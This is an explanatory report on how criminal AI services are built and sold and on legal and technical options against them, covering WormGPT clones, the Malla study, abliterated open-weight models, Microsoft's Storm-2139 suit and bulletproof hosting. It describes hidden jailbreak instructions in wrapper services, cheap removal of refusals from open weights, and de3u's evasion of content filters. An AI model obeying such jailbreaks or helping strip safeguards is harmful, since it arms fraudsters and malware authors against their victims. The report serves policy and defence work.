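# Enforcement options against criminally hosted AI models

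## How criminal AI services are built and sold

A criminal AI service sells access to an AI model and advertises it for crime. Its customers want malware, fake login pages, phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and other material that mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse to supply. Most sellers charge a monthly subscription, and many take cryptocurrency. The product looks like any other chat window. The trade became visible in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and sellers now advertise on hacking forums, Telegram channels and dark-web markets.

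Prosecutors can charge the operator of a criminal AI service, police can seize its servers, payment firms can refuse to process its payments, and an AI company can close the account through which the operator reaches its model. How well these measures work depends on how the service is built. If the operator resells access to another company's model, that company can cut off the access overnight, but it can't do this if the operator has a copy of the model.

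### Weights and refusals

A language model turns a user's words into a reply using billions of learned numbers, called weights. These are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has the files can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private. Customers reach their models through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests), so every request passes through computers the company controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change them.

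Two kinds of change to a model matter for crime. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on new examples to alter what it does. Abliteration means editing the weights, without retraining, so that the model stops refusing requests. Both work because refusals are learned in training and stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned. AI companies also protect their models by filtering requests, monitoring for misuse and banning abusive customers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these protections require control over access to the model, which a developer loses by publishing the weights. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily.

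Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. Anthropic's security researchers removed them from GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. GLM-5.3 had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The edited version refused between 2% and 12%, and its scores on science questions did not fall.

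Having or using an uncensored model, one that does not refuse harmful requests, is not in itself a crime. For example, a security tester has a legitimate reason to use one when writing attack code to test a client's own network.

### Wrappers, self-hosted services and downloads

Enforcement requires distinguishing between three arrangements, though journalists tend to call everything from a forum scam to a free download "dark AI" or "evil ChatGPT".

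A wrapper uses a commercial provider's model instead of one belonging to the operator. The operator opens an account with the provider, builds a web page or a Telegram bot, and writes a hidden instruction meant to make the model ignore its rules. Such an instruction is a form of jailbreak, the general term for text that gets a model past its safeguards. The software adds the instruction to each customer's message, sends both to the provider and passes the answer back. The provider receives every request and can close the account if it notices the misuse.

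The operator of a self-hosted service downloads open weights, may modify them, and runs them on machines he owns or rents. No AI company sees the traffic, but the operator must pay for and manage the hardware, and the expense and effort vary greatly with the model. GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and needs data-centre equipment, as Vonk notes, while small models run on an ordinary computer. Police can interrupt the service by seizing the servers, but an operator with a backup of the weights can start again elsewhere.

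When a modified model is distributed as a download, there is no service to interrupt because each user hosts their own copy. Someone posts the model on a public repository, and anyone can download it. The person who posts it may have no customers and no criminal purpose. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

Sellers who host models themselves also use downloaded ones. FreedomGPT, a service advertised on Hack Forums in 2023, charged $10 for 100 messages to the model Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. The same model was free on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository.

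### WormGPT and the clones

WormGPT was the first service to become famous. It appeared in June 2023, ran on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and drew heavy press attention within weeks, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The security journalist Brian Krebs then publicly identified its creator, and the service closed, which its vendor blamed on the media pressure.

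*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the trade, found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The addresses received $28,325 between July 20 and September 12, 2023, a reasonable income for under two months but tiny by the standards of organised cybercrime. The researchers paid for access and never received it, and other customers complained of the same thing on forums, so the researchers could not test how well WormGPT worked.

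Since the original WormGPT, sellers have launched a string of services called WormGPT, FraudGPT or EvilGPT. These typically cost €60 to €100 a month or about €550 a year, with private installations at €5,000. The security company Cato Networks examined two of the later WormGPTs, both sold on BreachForums, a criminal forum that has come back after repeated police takedowns. One, which a seller called "keanu" posted in February 2025, was a wrapper around xAI's model Grok. The other, from a seller called "xzin0vich" a few months earlier, used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

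Both sellers relied on hidden instructions, so a customer would have had trouble telling the products apart, but the products differ in who can stop them. Vitaly Simonovich, the Cato researcher, told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the instructions and revoke the seller's access, although he expected a cat-and-mouse game. Mistral cannot revoke access from anyone who runs Mixtral on their own machines. An investigator who knows only that a service is called WormGPT therefore does not yet know whom to contact.

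### What 212 samples showed

The Malla study (short for "malicious LLM application") remains valuable because Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington bought the products and tested them. They searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords and gathered 13,353 listings dating up to October 2023. Only 25 advertised a malicious AI service, and these led to 14 distinct services. The researchers added 198 "projects" from Poe and FlowGPT, public platforms where users publish chatbots made from an existing model and their own prompt. A chatbot counted as malicious if it gave a usable answer to a malicious request in at least one of three tries.

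The headline figure of 212 includes only 14 businesses that advertised in criminal venues. The other 198 were freely available chatbots on legitimate platforms, most of them made by people who had published only one.

The paid services and projects that the researchers could trace ran on eight models. Six belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, and customers could reach them only through those companies or through platforms that dealt with them. The other two, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, were open-weight. Of the 198 projects, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and only two used an open-weight model. The researchers worked out the model behind seven of the paid services from source code, network traffic and a classifier trained to recognise each model's style. Six of those seven services depended on OpenAI.

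The study classes two old OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, as "uncensored" because sellers got malicious code from them without a jailbreak. The label can mislead, because nobody outside OpenAI held the weights of either model. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which used them, therefore depended on a supplier as much as any wrapper does.

Lin and colleagues obtained working samples of nine services, two through free trials and seven by purchase, and tested each with 31 malicious requests, repeated three times. The table shows some of their results and each service's status as of March 2024.

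| Service | Price | What it ran on | Malicious code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | Gone: website shut |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | Gone: OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | Gone: OpenAI retired the model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | Gone: OpenAI retired the model |
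| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 29% | 27% | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | Gone: website shut |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% | Working |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% | 0% | Working |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | Working |

Price was a very poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month, yet Evil-GPT, at a flat $10, beat it on eight of the study's nine quality scores and tied on the ninth. The services also did poorly on harder tests. When the researchers asked for exploits (programs that use a particular software flaw to break in) against two known vulnerabilities in a call-centre program, they received 50, of which 22 compiled and none succeeded. Many of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

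The phishing emails were also weaker than human-written ones. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the AI-written emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older ones written by people. However, antivirus scanners caught almost none of the code that compiled, and two security professionals who reviewed 30 samples of it judged 26 to be malicious.

Five of the nine services had shut down by March 2024, as the last column of the table shows. OpenAI unintentionally shut down three of them when it retired two outdated models on January 4. Deliberate complaints achieved less. The researchers reported the 198 chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023, and months later 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still up. Of the 25 advertisements, 24 remained online, including those for services that no longer existed.

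### Luciferus

A more recent service, Luciferus, suggests where the trade is heading. On August 24, 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found it advertised on Exploit, a hacking forum (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). The seller, "Optimus_Prime", had joined the forum in April and pitched the product as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Buyers have some reason to prefer a model without safeguards, because a jailbreak stops working once the AI company patches it.

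The forum post offered subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, under the names Inquisitor, Archdevil and Prince of Darkness. The service's own website listed three tiers called Junior, Middle and Pro, at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos could not explain why the two lists differed. The forum post also offered customers with larger budgets a private version, with dedicated computing power and training on the buyer's own data, at a negotiated price.

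The seller also claimed that Luciferus runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (roughly, the individual numbers that make up the weights). Sophos could not verify this and had reasons to doubt it. Few sellers of $35 subscriptions have the money, data and expertise to train a new model of that size, and Sophos believes services like this mostly adapt open models. Its researchers assessed, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

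The low confidence matters because the enforcement options depend on how Luciferus gets access to Qwen. If it runs Qwen on rented machines, investigators would need to find those machines, and Alibaba can do nothing. If the seller instead pays a company for access to a hosted copy, that company could end the service in an afternoon.

Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a victim's computer. It returned source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so their test confirms that Luciferus answers such requests but not how good its answers are.

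### Why the stakes rose in 2026

The weak exploits of 2023 reflected the limits of that year's models. A self-hosted service can be only as good as the best weights its operator can download, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough forecast of what criminals will be able to run.

In the summer of 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones at hacking. Its testers gave models 70 short hacking problems, from beginner to expert level, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February, on the short problems. On the simulated network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That puts the lag at four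 to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Neither result shows that a criminal could use GLM-5.2 to break into a well-run company, since AISI's simulated networks have no defenders. AISI also warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the big jump that closed models made in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their software before attackers could.

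Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the base model of GLM-5.2 purely through further training. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that hacking ability developed faster than it had expected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In one test, the models had to write complete exploits for known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, on widely used open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

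Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so an independent measurement is useful. CAISI's evaluation, which Vonk summarises, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. The gap was wider on exploits, where GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% against 100% on one benchmark and 9.4% against 44.4% on another. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt. Despite the gap, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. In late October, the security firm Irregular also recorded its strongest result from an openly available model when GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

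Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect the copy on Z.ai's own servers, but a criminal with the weights can leave both out. That leaves the training, which Fasano and colleagues got past between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

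GLM-5.3 is not an isolated case. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 on their preliminary hacking tests, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

### What criminals actually use

None of this proves that criminals are moving to open-weight models. In the Malla sample, 196 of the 198 public chatbots and six of the seven traceable paid services ran on ordinary commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Criminals probably chose these because a commercial account needs no hardware and the models were better. When Lin and colleagues tested the underlying models directly, the two old OpenAI models beat both open-weight models at malicious code and phishing.

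Well-resourced attackers have done much the same. OpenAI reported in 2025 that government-linked groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using ChatGPT for malware, disinformation and research on targets. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using Claude to carry out large parts of their intrusions.

This evidence leans towards commercial models, which reflects where and when it was collected more than what criminals prefer. Poe and FlowGPT mainly offered commercial models, so their users built on those. OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the misuse that passes through their own systems, and nobody publishes equivalent reports on gangs that run models on rented servers. The Malla figures also date from 2023, when open-weight models were much worse than commercial ones.

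*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays an observation by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after the weights of the GLM-5.3 model were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence for his view, given how loud the warnings were. But five or six weeks is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to study it and publish their findings, and investigators can rarely tell from malicious code which model wrote it.

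Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects more change. He argues that no single task holds most cybercrime back, and that the gain will come from AI agents that help with many tasks at once and run privately, where no provider can monitor them. His forecast is plausible, and cost estimates give it some support. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the Claude models it matched.

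Most criminal use of AI probably still goes through companies that could see it if they looked, though the incentive to leave them has probably grown. Action against criminal AI services will miss offenders who lie to ChatGPT or who download a model and use it without telling anyone.

### Four questions for every lever

OpenAI's retirement of its Davinci models in January 2024 is a good test case for judging enforcement measures, although OpenAI did not intend it as enforcement.

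The sellers of WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT lost the model, which left them with nothing to sell, but they kept their customers, forum accounts and advertisements. Losing the model set them back much more than a seized web address would have, but much less than an arrest.

The effect of a takedown depends partly on how quickly the seller can replace the model. The sellers could have reached other commercial models by opening new accounts, yet none of the three services was back by March. The newer models may have refused too many requests, or the sellers may have lost interest. An operator with a copy of open weights would not have had to replace the model. Estimates of recovery speed should also include displacement, the move of sellers or customers to another service after a takedown. One seller's permanent exit matters little if a rival can absorb the customers within a week.

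Enforcement can also harm lawful users. OpenAI's law-abiding customers lost access to the old models too and had to rewrite their software. Removing an uncensored model from a public repository harms researchers and security testers, and a raid on a hosting company can knock its lawful clients offline.

Who can act against a criminal AI service depends on where the model runs and how widely it has been copied. In this case, one American company could act, and it needed no warrant. If the service runs a copy of Qwen on a rented server, the hosting firm or the police in the server's country might be able to act, but they may not want to help. Nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

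## Criminal charges and civil suits against operators

Most computer-crime laws punish the person who breaks into a computer, but the operator of a criminal AI service may only sell access to a model, while his customers send the phishing emails and plant the malware. A prosecutor can charge him with supplying a tool for crime, which is a separate offence in many countries, or with taking part in his customers' crimes. Both charges usually depend on what he intended, since an intruder and a security tester can use the same model.

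### Supplying a tool for crime

Many national laws on criminal tools follow Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. The article requires member countries to punish anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority, produces, sells or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. The offender must also intend that someone use the program to commit one of those crimes. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise between covering every program that criminals might misuse and covering only those with no lawful use, a standard they feared prosecutors could almost never meet. A separate paragraph exempts tools meant for authorised security testing.

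The wording fits criminal AI services imperfectly. It covers illegal access, illegal interception, and interference with data or systems. Fraud is in a separate article and isn't covered, so the operator of a chatbot that writes malware is easier to prosecute than the operator of one that drafts fake invoices. An uncensored model also answers questions about chemistry or tax, so a defence lawyer could argue that hacking is not its main purpose. The prosecutor has a stronger case if the operator fine-tuned the model on malware or wrote hidden instructions telling it to help with attacks, because the operator then adapted it himself.

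Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, has the same design test and intent requirement. Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least two years.

In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer any "article", including a program or data, with the intention that it be used for hacking, whatever it was designed for. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that it is *likely* to be used for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want it to be. Read literally, this could catch the maker of any popular security testing tool, who must know that some users are criminals. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore advises prosecutors to consider whether the article is sold through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful work.

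The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years. The Fraud Act 2006 has a parallel offence of making or supplying articles for use in fraud, with a maximum of ten years, so a British prosecutor has good reason to prefer it when a service helps customers steal money.

### The American route

The United States has no general offence of making hacking software. When it joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to programs designed to damage data or disrupt systems. Narrower statutes cover wiretapping devices and trafficking in stolen passwords. For most other tools, prosecutors must connect the seller to crimes customers committed or planned.

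Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. Aiding and abetting requires that the seller helped with a crime and meant to help it succeed. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and a seller can be charged with joining or assisting his customers' scheme.

Two Supreme Court cases help show when a supplier becomes part of a customer's conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the court refused to treat people who had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could use. Morphine was a restricted product, the quantities were suspicious, and the wholesaler had encouraged the sales. A company that sells general access to a model looks more like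 the sellers in *Falcone*, unless it learns that a customer is committing crimes and helps the customer commit more.

### How prosecutors proved intent against malware sellers

Sellers of remote-access tools have already tested the defence that an AI operator would probably use. These programs let someone control a computer from a distance, and IT departments use them every day.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, sold a remote-access tool called NanoCore for $25 and advertised it on Hack Forums, a site popular with novice hackers. He said publicly that he had built it for lawful users and had cut off buyers he caught misusing it. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he had supplied it to people he knew would use it for break-ins. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

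Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold LuminosityLink to more than 6,000 customers for $39.99 each. He too called it a tool for system administrators, but he advertised that it could be installed without the computer owner noticing, and he helped customers who asked how to use it on machines that weren't theirs. A court sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2018.

Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided where the legal limit was. The evidence against them still shows what investigators look for. One sign is a program that hides from the computer's owner, because an administrator has little use for that feature. Another is a seller who answers questions about victims, because that seller can hardly claim not to know about them.

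Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* recounts that ransomware gangs favour cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool that testers use to simulate attacks. In 2023, Microsoft and partners including Fortra, the company that sells Cobalt Strike, went to court to target the servers hosting cracked copies. Cobalt Strike may be more useful to a serious attacker than NanoCore was, but Fortra sells it to security professionals and helps pursue the people who steal it.

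### Luciferus and Abliteration AI

Selling Luciferus would be illegal almost anywhere. The model wrote a remote access trojan on request, and its seller advertised it on a hacking forum, which is strong evidence of intent.

A British prosecutor would still have difficulty identifying the "article" the seller had supplied, because his customers receive access to a model but never the model itself. The prosecutor could treat the malware the model writes as the article, or use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which punishes acts that encourage or assist an offence and does not require an article.

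Abliteration AI is much harder to classify. According to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company began offering a modified version of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and says it removed much of the model's refusal behaviour. It keeps the modified weights on its own machines and sells access through an API. It advertises the model for offensive security work and testing AI agents, including whether a bank's agent can be tricked into unauthorised actions. Business customers can add their own safety rules and keep logs.

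On these facts, a prosecution would probably fail in most countries. The company sells openly for a lawful purpose, and there is no public evidence that it wants its customers to commit crimes. Abliteration makes a model more willing to answer all kinds of requests, so it is weak evidence that anyone adapted the model *primarily* for hacking.

famesystems reports that Abliteration AI does not require standard identity checks and, for regular access, does not store prompts or answers. The company argues that identity checks are poor at separating lawful users from abusive ones. Not storing prompts also protects security firms that handle their clients' secrets, but it leaves investigators little evidence if a customer uses the model to break into someone's network.

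Under the UK's "likely to be used" test, a prosecutor might argue that a company selling such a model to unidentified customers must expect some of them to be criminals. American courts recognise wilful blindness, which means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Ordinary privacy measures would not prove wilful blindness, but continuing to serve a customer after receiving complaints about him would come much closer to proving it.

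Abliteration AI blocks self-harm content and sexual content involving children, so it has some means of refusing requests. A court might ask why it doesn't also refuse requests that are obviously criminal. The company could reply that a request for attack code looks the same whether it comes from a security tester or a criminal.

### EvilTokens and the missing prosecutions

There appears to be no publicly known conviction for running a WormGPT-style service. Some cases may be sealed or have gone unnoticed outside the local press, but there is no established precedent.

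The closest case is EvilTokens, which combined a phishing kit with an AI assistant. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that it launched in February 2026 and cost $1,500 to join, then $500 a month. The kit tricked victims into approving a criminal's login to their email. The assistant then searched the inbox for wire transfers, identified who could authorise payments and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes.

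Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit that helps health organisations share information about cyber threats, sued in a US federal court and obtained permission to take the service offline. They and their partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes the role of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the investigation.

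London's Metropolitan Police arrested two alleged operators, aged 32 and 38, in September on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. Greig reports that police released both on bail while the investigation continued. No charges were publicly known by early December.

Prosecuting the suspected offences would avoid most of the difficulties of prosecuting the operator of a general-purpose model. EvilTokens had preset prompts for finding an organisation's "money movers", so a prosecutor would not need to show that every use of its underlying models was criminal. A plain chatbot with its refusals removed would provide much less evidence of this kind.

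### Laws aimed at particular tools and images

Legislators can make such cases easier by writing an offence that names the type of tool. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Anyone relying on the offence should check its start date, because UK offences often take effect months after Parliament approves them.

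The offence depends on what the tool is for, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show what a customer did with it. Parliament could hardly copy this approach for hacking, because security testers need attack code, whereas only a few authorised bodies need to generate abuse images.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, took effect on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act relies on regulators to impose fines, which could hurt a company that wants to do business in Europe. But a regulator can't fine an anonymous seller on Telegram until someone identifies him.

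US law has done more to restrict sexually explicit fakes than the tools used to make them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish such fakes of identifiable adults without their consent. Prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the material is not a matter of public concern. The Act also lets the government take property used in the offence.

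In June 2026 the Justice Department used that power to seize CFake.com and SOCFake.com, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Act. Investigators obtained federal warrants and redirected both domains to police notices. French authorities arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom they accuse of being a CFake administrator, after receiving evidence from Italian police under the Budapest Convention. The French authorities counted about 300,000 images, 7,000 videos and 200,000 user accounts.

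Three months later, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 other sites with fake sexual images of about 1,200 people. Cole (2026) reports in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that Bragg, when asked for his legal basis, cited New York's 2023 law against sexually explicit deepfakes. He said his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan", a condition that almost every public website meets.

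These cases are useful precedents for seizing domains, but the offence in each was publishing images. A service that generates images privately for each customer, or a chatbot that sells malware, would not necessarily fall under the same provisions. Prosecutions under the Take It Down Act can also lead to long sentences for individuals. Cole reports that the first man convicted under it, James Strahler, received 15 years for crimes that also included threats of violence against many victims.

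### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Companies have acted faster than prosecutors against the resale of AI models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It accused the group, which it calls Storm-2139, of breaking into its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the scheme in detail. Members of the group allegedly collected stolen API keys, the long passwords that customers' software uses to reach the service. Users ran a program called de3u, which gave them a simple page for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model. It sent each request to an intermediary server, which attached a stolen key and passed the request to Microsoft. The paying customer who owned the key got the bill. (How cloud companies can stop such theft is a question of supply.)

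De3u also tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts to make them safer, and showed users when a filter had blocked a request. This helped them learn which wording worked. Microsoft alleges users generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft sued under seven headings:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering its computers with stolen keys |
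| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting around the controls on its copyrighted software |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Supplying technology primarily designed to get around those controls |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Distributing harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeering law (RICO) | Running a joint enterprise through wire fraud and access-device fraud |
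| Trespass to chattels | Interfering with its computers |
| Tortious interference | Draining the accounts of customers who had contracts with it |

The copyright claims are the most inventive. Microsoft argues that its content filters are creative software and that its key system legally protects them, so a tool for evading both breaks copyright law. For each of its two copyright claims, it sought $200 to $2,500 per violation for at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. A successful racketeering claim would triple the damages awarded under it. If courts more widely accepted the argument against trafficking in evasion tools, AI companies could use it against sellers of jailbreak tools, but they would still have to show that their safeguards control access to a copyrighted work.

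Microsoft also had to explain why a court in Virginia should have jurisdiction over people in Iran or Vietnam. It pointed out that the companies running the .org and .net domains are based in Reston, Virginia, and that the group had saved images to an Amazon server in the state. A local court order could therefore cover the group's site, aitism.net, wherever its owner lived.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize the website. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Group members began guessing at one another's identities, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame their associates. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

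By February, Microsoft had named four defendants in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025): Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The amended complaint accuses Yuen only of trafficking and racketeering, because his alleged version of the software targeted Google's cloud. Microsoft had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect but kept the right to refile them, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

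The infighting, which Microsoft presents as proof of a powerful deterrent, certainly produced leads and frightened some members. But the company had already replaced the stolen keys by about September 2024, three months before it sued, and according to its complaint, this stopped that round of theft. The suit added the loss of a website and the exposure of people who had relied on being anonymous.

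No final judgment or arrest in the case is publicly known. In its history of its cases, Microsoft reports the domain seizure and the group's lost revenue, but no damages.

All seven claims depend on harm to Microsoft's systems, brand or customers. If an operator runs open weights on a rented server, the model's developer has no stolen keys or breached computers to sue over. Another company may still be able to sue. EvilTokens attacked Microsoft's email customers, which gave Microsoft a reason to sue even though the service used other companies' AI.

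### Operators who cannot be extradited

A conviction usually requires an arrest, and many operators live where American or British police can't arrange one. The Russian constitution and Chinese law both forbid extraditing the country's own citizens. Of the four people Microsoft named, only Krysiak lives in a country with a working extradition treaty with the United States. Iran and Vietnam have none, and the agreement with Hong Kong ended in 2020.

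Some suspects expose themselves to arrest by travelling. In 2013, police in Moldova arrested Alex Yücel, a Swede who helped create the remote-access malware Blackshades. Moldova sent him to New York, where a judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison.

Other operators are tried in their home countries. According to Microsoft, an Egyptian court in February 2026 gave prison sentences of two to three years to Abanoub Nady and other members of a group that sold phishing kits. Microsoft had seized 240 of the group's domains in November 2024. Police in Nigeria made arrests linked to RaccoonO365, a phishing service that had added an AI product. When a member of the Budapest Convention refuses to extradite someone because of his nationality, the requesting country can require it to consider prosecuting him itself. Russia, China and Iran have not joined the convention.

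Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) counts lost infrastructure and damaged reputations as results against people it describes as beyond the reach of law enforcement. Publicity can sometimes be enough to close a service. The original WormGPT closed after a journalist named its creator, with no reported arrest. But being named in an American court filing is less of a threat to an operator whose government tolerates him and whose customers know him only by a nickname.

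Civil courts can proceed without the defendant. When Google sued two alleged botnet operators, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, they ignored the case, then hired lawyers to contest it. The judge ruled against them by default after they failed to cooperate in exchanging evidence, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*.

A civil ruling can't put anyone in prison, but it can bind companies that the operator needs. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, which later took the Storm-2139 case, entered a default judgment against Dmitry Chupakhin. The judge told Microsoft to mail the injunction to every domain provider on an attached list.

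## Seizing and sanctioning bulletproof hosts

An operator who is safe from extradition still needs a server that his customers can reach. Ordinary hosting companies usually close an account once they learn a criminal is using it, so many criminals rent from bulletproof hosts, which promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Since early 2025 the United States, Britain, Australia and the EU have imposed sanctions on several of these companies, and Dutch investigators have raided data centres. The hosts' known customers mostly run phishing sites, botnets (networks of infected computers) and ransomware (malware that locks victims' files until they pay), but a criminal AI service could rent from them too.

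### How a bulletproof host works

To put a customer online, a host needs a machine, an IP address (the number other computers use to find the machine) and a connection to the rest of the internet. Smaller networks buy that connection from larger ones, called upstream providers.

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, which made them easy to spot because so much crime came from a few blocks of addresses. Later hosts rented servers from legitimate companies and resold them, mixing criminal traffic with everyone else's. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes how large providers lease blocks of infrastructure to resellers, who rent them out with fewer restrictions. A bank's complaint about a phishing page may have to go through the company that holds the address and then a reseller before it reaches the bulletproof host, which ignores it.

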